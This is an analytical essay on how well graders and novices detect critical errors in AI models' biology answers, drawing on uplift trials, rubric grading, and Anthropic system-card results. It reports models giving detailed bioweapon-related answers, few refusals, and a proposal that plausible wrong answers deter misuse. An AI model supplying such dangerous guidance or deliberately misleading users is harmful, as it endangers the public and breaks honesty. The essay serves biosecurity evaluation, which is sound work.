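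Many of the downgraded answers gave a generic vector (the DNA that carries a gene into the plant) when the rubric required a specific one. The experts followed the rubric rather than their own discretion. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely. The judges may have missed a critical omission, or the rubric may have treated a trivial one as critical.

Even after the researchers had tuned the instructions, the judges also occasionally credited an answer with information it did not contain, and they could not check facts. The institute ran its grader ten times on each answer and took the median, which removes occasional errors but not a mistake the grader makes every time.

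### RAND's automated grading of laboratory protocols

RAND, a US research organisation, tried to automate this kind of marking in biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models knowledge questions and asked them to write protocols for common laboratory techniques that people could use to make proxies for biological threats. An LLM judge, which RAND calls an autograder, marked the protocols against rubrics the team wrote.

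GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. RAND's summary does not name the other nine models or explain how the team built the rubrics. Scores rose with general reasoning ability, and R1 reasons better than GPT-4, so R1 was probably not among the models tested. The study is therefore useful evidence about grading, but not about R1's answers.

In preliminary tests, the autograder matched human experts at scoring answers with these rubrics. Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study before anyone draws firm conclusions. Even a firm result would have the same limitation as the 88% agreement on FORTRESS. The experts and the autograder used the same rubric questions, so both would miss an error that no question covers.

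The RAND team lists the order of steps and the clarity of the instructions as problems it still has to solve in its rubrics. Order is difficult because a checklist treats each step separately. If a bread rubric lists kneading, rising, shaping and baking, a recipe that puts baking before rising still includes all four. The rubric's writer can add an item about the order of those two steps, but a 20-step procedure has 190 pairs, and only someone who knows the task can tell which ones matter. Clarity is difficult because it depends on the reader, so a rubric has to specify whether the recipe is for a baker or a beginner.

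An earlier paper, *BioPlanner* (2023), warns that automatic measures which compare a protocol's wording with a reference text might miss small differences, including the order of actions. It used GPT-4 to convert protocols into pseudocode, a list of commands resembling a computer program, which makes the order explicit.

A later RAND paper, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of instructing a judge and recommends avoiding overly complex prompts. The best method, "single rubric", reduced the grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to RAND's baseline autograders. It did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and cost far less. The paper recommends using such judges to replace or assist non-expert graders, which is sensible, but matching a non-expert is a low standard for finding a critical error.

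*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer test, makes the judge consider one criterion at a time. In each of its 149 tasks, a model is given a published laboratory protocol and a scientist's request to extend or change it. Marking each criterion separately should make the judge less likely to give an undeserved mark because the answer is impressive overall. The judge could still miss that two individually reasonable instructions don't work together, unless a criterion covers the combination.

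Even models much newer than R1 lose many marks on this test. The highest score was 59.2%, from Claude Opus 5, according to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*. Benchling sells software to laboratories and helped create the test, so it is reporting on its own work. Benchling describes answers that "sound sensible on paper" but don't account for how experiments behave. A grader without practical experience could easily miss this problem.

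For chemistry, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that rubric marking can miss small mistakes that make a procedure useless, while comparison with a reference answer agrees better with experts. This may be because a comparison can expose errors that no rubric question covers. For example, a grader comparing two bread recipes would notice if one called for lukewarm water and the other for boiling water, which kills yeast. If both called for boiling water, the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

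### Critical failures in Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run trials that count critical failures in long protocols, and it describes them in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. In a trial described in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, biologists with PhDs used a model to help them write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte, a consultancy, designed the trial and the rubric.

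The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail. Anthropic used a rubric with 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates". Failing any one gate would guarantee that the whole procedure failed. The two cards give these results for the groups that had a model's help:

| Model that helped the group | Average rubric score | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
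| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not given | 4.3 | 3 |

A percentage score lets good work on one part of a protocol offset bad work on another, but nothing offsets a failed gate. The groups that used Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same average score, 0.50 and 0.52, although the Opus 4 group made nearly two more critical failures per protocol. The groups had different time limits, so this is a poor comparison of the models, but it is a fair comparison of the two scoring methods because both were applied to the same protocols.

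The protocols in the Mythos Preview group passed about 76% of the gates on average, but none of the 12 participants produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. If a protocol had an independent 76% chance of passing each gate, it would pass all 18 less than 1% of the time.

Anthropic first planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The change seems to make sense because, by the independence formula, only about 0.6% of protocols would have no failures at an average of 4.5, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. If failures cluster in the worst protocols, some protocols could be free of failures even at a higher average.

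The number of failures shows how far a protocol is from working. To find how many protocols work, a reader needs the share with no critical failures, because one is enough to make a protocol fail. That share was zero in the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic also warns that even a protocol with a perfect score would be hard to carry out.

Most of these figures measure what a trained biologist can write with a model's help, not the model's own answers. The exception is five runs in which Mythos Preview worked without a human participant but with extra tools. Its protocols had three to five critical failures each, averaging 4.0. A comparable test of R1 would be far more informative than its FORTRESS score, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no human trial by DeepSeek. Of the seven developers it compares, only Anthropic had one.

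The Mythos Preview card does not state who graded the virology protocols or how often the graders agreed. Anthropic gives more detail about the grading in some of its other trials. Several outside experts independently graded the plans in a separate biology trial for the same card, and biodefence experts graded plans with a detailed rubric in earlier trials.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the 18 gates are the right ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes developers for releasing too little information for readers to interpret evaluations other than benchmarks. Like any rubric, a list of gates covers only the errors its writers foresaw.

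Anthropic also used free-form expert review, which can find unforeseen errors. One expert reported that Mythos Preview had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure. Several experts found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about, but one cautioned that people may struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. A long procedure can cross several fields, so one expert may grade some steps as a specialist and others almost as a beginner.

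Current models may be more capable than these results suggest. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet help make novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The outside reviewers in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* have since urged the company to run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments.

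### Fifteen experts and an unnamed model

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 15 experts grade 942 answers from an open-source model to pilot the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They withheld the model's name because it refused only about 8% of the prompts and they feared that publicising its performance could be dangerous. Readers therefore can't assume the results are R1's.

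The graders included microbiologists with PhD-level training, biosecurity specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states conduct covert operations. Each expert received about 200 to 400 answers, so each answer had roughly three to six graders. The benchmark has no answer key, so the experts relied on their own knowledge. They scored accuracy and completeness separately, from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Average | Answers scoring 6 or more | Answers scoring 8 or more |
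|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |

On the accuracy scale, a score of 6 means an answer is mostly accurate but has at least one significant error that affects its reliability. A score of 8 means it has only minor errors. About a quarter of the answers scored at least 6 but less than 8, so an answer could count as accurate at the lower threshold and still contain a significant error.

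Omissions were the bigger problem. Only 13% of the answers reached a completeness score of 8, which means capturing all the essential steps. Grading accuracy alone would have made the model look much more useful than it was.

Ackerman and colleagues don't give the share of answers that scored at least 8 for both accuracy and completeness, but their other results imply that it was about 10%. The experts also scored how hazardous each answer would be if published. Of all answers, 5.0% scored at least 8 for hazard, 1.0% did so on all three measures, and 14.3% did so for hazard, for both accuracy and completeness, or for all three. The share that scored at least 8 for both accuracy and completeness is therefore 14.3 − 5.0 + 1.0, or 10.3%.

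This estimate depends on the paper's overall table. The breakdown by topic gives figures for the "either" measure that are too high to average 14.3%, apparently because it uses a looser definition. The 10% is also not the share of answers that were working weapons procedures, because the prompts also covered planning and other non-laboratory matters, and a completeness score of 8 does not guarantee enough detail to succeed.

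The researchers' method of combining scores could hide a critical error. They took the median score for each answer, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and calculated a new median. Suppose three bakers score a recipe 9, 9 and 3 for accuracy, and the third scores it low because only she noticed the boiling water. This method discards her score and records a 9. The median alone would also be 9, and the researchers found that discarding outliers changed their medians by less than 2%.

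As an alternative, the researchers mention a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores over several rounds after seeing the group's responses. It takes longer, but it would give a grader who alone spotted an error a chance to explain it. The paper does not report how closely the graders agreed before the researchers removed the outliers.

The experts also rated how likely they would be to accept each answer instead of trying another prompt or looking elsewhere. The average rating was 81 out of 100, even though the answers' average completeness was below 5. Experts may accept an incomplete answer because it still helps them, or because they can supply the rest themselves, so an expert's willingness to accept an answer is weak evidence that it is complete.

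### What experts told the newspapers

Two American newspapers published more alarming expert opinions in 2026. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several had given them detailed answers about biological weapons, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask.

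The Wall Street Journal published a similar report about ChatGPT. Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations and found some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow, according to the South Korean outlet Herald Business.

These opinions deserve some weight because the reviewers had relevant knowledge and considered whether the answers were right and usable, which a harm classifier does not do. But neither account mentions DeepSeek, or gives the number of answers the experts read or the share they judged accurate. A reviewer who read hundreds of answers could truthfully describe the worst three without giving any idea of the error rate. An answer can also be accurate and easy to follow but leave out a critical step, as most answers in the bacterial pilot seem to have done.

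Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm, although they acknowledged continuing risks. Their point about public information concerns uplift and doesn't dispute the experts' view that the answers were accurate. If anything, it supports that view, since an answer that matches published sources is more likely to be right. It also doesn't rule out uplift, because a model might save someone the work of finding scattered facts and putting them in the right order.

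The claim that the answers do not enable harm is harder to check without seeing them. SFist reports that experts say an attack would still require considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the company's safeguards had become significantly stronger and that it trains its models to refuse such requests, but this is not evidence of whether the earlier answers were correct.

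### Blinding, several graders and published agreement

Graders who know which model wrote an answer may let the model's reputation affect their scores, and blinding prevents this. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of ordinary laboratory procedures, eight people with three to five years of relevant experience checked the scores of LLM judges. Two of them marked each sampled answer independently, without knowing which model had written it or what score the LLM judges had given.

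An earlier study shows why hiding the judge's score matters. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three experts reviewed an LLM judge's verdicts on 18 biomedical protocols. They rated 80.4% of the verdicts correct on average across five criteria, and 71.3% on the worst criterion. The experts agreed well, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two markers) of 0.86. But they had read the judge's reasons before deciding, so a persuasive explanation could have misled all three in the same way.

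Extra graders help most if the evaluator follows up every report of a critical error. Suppose each grader has an independent 70% chance of noticing that the water is too hot. Three graders will all miss the error less than 3% of the time. If the evaluator goes by majority vote, they catch it only about 78% of the time, because a single grader who notices it is outvoted. Some reports will be false alarms, so the graders need to discuss them. Graders with the same training may also miss the same errors, so the chance that all three miss one could be higher than 3%.

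Published agreement figures show how much a result depends on who graded it, and can show which questions people and LLM judges answer consistently. On general research tasks, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement between people and LLM judges with macro F1, on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no marks, but 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. This favours asking graders whether a mistake would make the procedure fail over asking them to score accuracy from 0 to 10, although technical procedures may give different results.

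Graders can agree perfectly on an answer because they have all missed the same error. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator could plant known critical errors in harmless procedures, mix those procedures with sound ones, and count how many of the errors the graders catch.

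## Whether a novice can tell sound guidance from wrong guidance

No known published study has given R1's answers to novices, so it is unknown how often a beginner would notice a critical error in one. The best substitutes are two trials from February 2026 in which novices used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work in a laboratory, but they made a large difference on biology tasks done at a computer.

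Neither trial directly measured whether novices could spot errors. They give only indirect evidence, such as how far people got and how sure they were of wrong answers. A direct test would show novices a mixture of sound and faulty procedures and record how often they accept each kind. Both rates matter, because a novice who rejects every procedure avoids the faulty ones but can't use the sound ones, and one who accepts 90% of both kinds can't tell them apart.

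### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people eight weeks to teach themselves laboratory techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The organisers blocked models from other companies, so nobody used R1.

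The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A wrong answer from a model could therefore delay them by days.

Three of the five tasks together modelled the core of a method for producing a virus, using harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the ratio of the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

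Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that most novices fail at this work with or without a model, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

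People with models also tended to get further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate than people without models on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 out of 17 steps, but in both counts people with models did better on all but one step.

### What participants did with wrong answers

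The trial's best evidence on error-spotting comes from the cloning task, in which participants had to join pieces of DNA in the right order. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

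So at least some participants probably followed wrong advice without noticing. They saved time at the start but lost it later. Everyone in the trial had taken a four-hour course on using language models that covered how to reduce hallucinations, but this had not solved the problem. Cloning was also the only task in which the model group did worse at the final step.

Participants did learn that the models had limits. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models came to think them less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. But someone can lose confidence in a model without being able to tell which sentence in an answer is wrong.

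Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. They offer this as one explanation for the gap between the models' high test scores and the laboratory results, along with the possibility that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, which suggests that more conversation with a model is not enough by itself.

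### Novices on computer-based tasks

Scale AI, which built FORTRESS, and SecureBio ran the second trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one coding task or one long design task.

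The paper's text names o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Deep Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, along with "a range of other models" broken down in a chart. None of the named models is from DeepSeek. Even if R1 was among the others, the results would not isolate its effect, because participants could switch between models freely.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for novices with models, so those with models were right about three and a half times as often. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracies. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

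*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, objects that being right 17% of the time is still a low level of competence. The objection is fair if a reader takes the multiplier to mean that novices became reliable, because a person with that accuracy would be a poor guide to any procedure.

But the tests were also very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts 22.2%, so a low score does not mean that someone did badly by professional standards. The comparison with experts favours the novices, though, because they had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

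The blog post also objects to the finding that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, arguing that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a refusal. This is plausible, and it limits what we can conclude about misuse from the trial. The objection matters less for R1, which seldom refuses.

### Checking, trust and confidence

On most of the tests, models working alone scored higher than novices who used them. On SecureBio's test of basic laboratory methods, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. If a participant had asked a model with 49.2% accuracy every question and copied its answers, they would also have scored 49.2%. If they had instead scored 25.3% without correcting any of the model's mistakes, they would have failed to submit about half of its correct answers.

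The real participants used several models and asked questions in their own way, so some of the loss probably came from poor questions rather than from rejecting good answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that novices can reliably identify the sound parts of a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The paper reports that 83.1% of participants tried to verify a model's output and that 51.9% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. These percentages fit 64 and 40 out of 77, but the study had fewer than 77 people, so the researchers probably counted some people once for each set of tasks. A language model also did much of the labelling, so the figures are approximate.

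A novice who tries to check an answer may not be able to. If the novice asks two models about the temperature of the water and gets different answers, at least one is wrong, but the novice doesn't know which. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement will give the novice false confidence.

The trial's confidence ratings come closest to answering this question. Participants with models who said they were 100% confident scored about 0.45 out of 1 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident participants without models. The models therefore made people's confidence a somewhat better guide to whether they were right, but people who were certain could still be wrong more often than not.

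Models also made people more confident overall, and the paper's chart shows far more confidence ratings near the maximum among people with models. Higher confidence can increase the number of confident mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose people with models are certain of 60% of their answers and people without models are certain of 30%. If the scores above are shares of correct answers, 33% of all answers in the first group would be both certain and wrong, compared with about 20% in the second.

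Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal is easy to recognise and sends the person elsewhere, while a wrong answer wastes their time. The paper describes no test in which a model misled people on purpose. If the argument is right, R1's accidental errors may give some protection that its refusals do not, but nobody could rely on that protection without knowing how often the errors occur.

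### Why the two results can both hold

| | Active Site trial | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding at a computer |
| With models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| With the internet alone | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Estimated ratio for a typical task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | About 3.5, from the accuracies |

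These results measure different abilities. A written question usually asks for one decision, while a laboratory task requires many correct decisions in a row, and one critical error can make the whole task fail. Someone could get much better at answering single questions and still rarely complete a procedure.

A written test also gives no feedback when an answer is wrong, so a novice can write that yeast needs boiling water, feel sure of it and move on. In a kitchen, a baker whose loaf stays flat at least learns that something went wrong, though not whether the fault was the water, the yeast, the flour or the time.

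Finding the fault by trial and error is slow. If one of 20 steps is wrong and the baker corrects one step per loaf, in random order, it takes 10.5 loaves on average to reach the faulty step. This assumes that the baker knows the correct version of each step, which a novice doesn't. Two critical errors are worse, because correcting only one still gives a bad loaf. If the baker stops boiling the water but the oven is also far too cool, the loaf fails again, and the baker may decide that the water wasn't the problem and go back to boiling it.

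The laboratory results fit this account fairly well. A beginner can soon see that cells have died and try again, and people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without them. In the cloning task, participants could get their DNA sequenced within 24 hours. From the result they could tell that the product was wrong, but not necessarily whether the plan, the materials or the handling had caused the problem. The tasks differed in other ways too, so feedback is only one possible reason the results differed.

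A person working alone might get less feedback than the participants in Hong and colleagues' study. Staff tested the finished samples against fixed criteria, and the study supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues also note that participants did not have to buy materials, set up the laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### How far the results apply to R1

On written questions, R1 would probably have helped novices about as much as the models in the trial did. Four of the trial's eight problem sets were the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used, and R1-0528 with browsing scored only a few points below a model that roughly matched o3. The original R1 also reportedly scored 38.6% on the virology test, compared with 27.7% for novices using models, although the two question sets were not identical.

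R1 might have helped less in the laboratory. In OpenAI's tests, R1-0528 was much worse than o3 at finding the fault in a failed protocol, which a novice needs to do after a failed attempt. R1 also can't read images, and 60% of the people with access to models in the Active Site trial uploaded some. Its inability to read images may be only a small disadvantage, because people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

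R1's readiness to answer would have given it little advantage in that trial, because refusals are unlikely to explain the low completion rates. The tasks were harmless, and Hong and colleagues' participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters companies add to block dangerous requests.

The trial's age matters less for R1 than for current models. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, so participants used models from about the same time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better tools or more skilled users could get more out of a model, and this warning also applies to any estimate for R1.

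### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much the errors in R1's answers hinder a novice depends partly on what else the novice lacks. If making a weapon requires skill that people can gain only through long practice beside an expert, even a perfect written answer may not be enough. Wrong or missing steps matter much more if written guidance can replace most of that skill.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND essay by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argues for the second view. It claims that AI companies' safety assessments overstate the protection that tacit knowledge provides. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on Georgetown University's international affairs site, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that assessments give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down and too little to tacit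 knowledge and the difficulty of combining the stages of a programme.

Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal scientific training but taught himself enough to build a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reports that they consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. If they are right, a lack of formal training would not necessarily stop a determined person.

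One success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how many people could do it. To estimate that, we would need to know how many tried and failed, and failures leave fewer records. The case also concerns explosives, which may require different skills from biology. According to the same commentary, the man's notes show that he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and make choices that depended on his circumstances. He seems to have gained practical skill by himself, which is evidence that a teacher isn't necessary, though practice may still be.

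Third, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words. They break it into separate abilities and argue that a model could describe many of them. Their evidence that text can convey such work is past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses.

Even if much of a skill can be put into words, the words may not be enough to teach it. The instruction "Knead until the dough is elastic" is accurate, but a beginner still has to learn what elastic dough feels like. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests that seeing a technique helped in ways that reading about it did not, although it also suggests that videos can convey tacit knowledge without a teacher.

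Other results from the trial support Brent and McKelvey's view. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without help from a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than they had expected for a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, although their planning figures had assumed 53%. In cloning, the models' reported failures were wrong sequences and wrong materials, which are errors in written information rather than manual skill.

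In their preprint *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. All three are older than R1, and Llama is open-weight. If the claim is right, such guidance was available in a downloadable model before R1 existed.

Telling sound guidance from wrong guidance is the step that most needs evidence from novices. Brent and McKelvey themselves held the conversations with the models, and RAND's summary does not mention anyone carrying out the instructions. A knowledgeable user can ask precise questions and ignore a bad suggestion, so their conversations may have gone better than a beginner's would. Accurate guidance in their conversations therefore doesn't show that a novice would get the same guidance or recognise it among wrong answers.

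The laboratory trial tested newer models with actual beginners, and only four of 77 completed a simplified version of such work. This is evidence against the claim that models can already guide almost any motivated person to success, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they make success somewhat more likely, which is compatible with the estimate of 1.42. A strongly motivated person might also keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

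Brent and McKelvey also have in mind people who already have some skill, a group neither novice trial tested. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that models can replace some knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain. If so, the most worrying R1 user would be someone who knows enough to catch most of its errors and lacks only a few pieces of information, rather than a complete beginner.

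### R1's visible reasoning

Seeing R1's reasoning could help people spot errors, or it could make them trust the answer too much. Neither novice trial compared people who saw a model's reasoning with people who saw only its answer, so we can only infer the effect from more general evidence.

R1's visible reasoning could help a novice see which steps may be wrong. If the reasoning alternates between several water temperatures but the final recipe gives only one, a novice who reads the reasoning knows to check that step, while the recipe alone shows no uncertainty. How useful this is depends on whether the reasoning shows more uncertainty over wrong steps than over right ones.

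Suppose a 20-step recipe has one wrong step, and R1 hedges on 60% of wrong steps and 20% of right ones. On average it would hedge on 4.4 steps per recipe, and about 14% of those would be wrong, compared with 5% of all steps. An expert could quickly check the four or five hedged steps. A novice would have fewer steps to suspect but might still be unable to tell which, if any, was wrong. If R1 hedges equally often on right and wrong steps, its hedging doesn't help the reader find the error.

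The length of the model's reasoning is another obstacle. R1-0528 averaged 23,000 tokens per mathematics competition question, or roughly 17,000 words, which would take more than an hour to read. Its reasoning about a practical procedure may be much shorter, but many users will probably still skim it or go straight to the answer.

A reader who skims may notice mainly that R1 has checked its work. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with models wrote more step-by-step lists and expressed more confidence, but their answers became slightly less clear and were still often wrong. The trial doesn't show that the step-by-step style caused the confidence, since having a capable model could explain both.

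R1's reasoning is most likely to help a novice whose own question contains the mistake, such as using boiling water for the yeast. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 may note the problem in its reasoning but follow the prompt anyway. The novice would have to read far enough to find that brief doubt, then trust it over the finished instructions.
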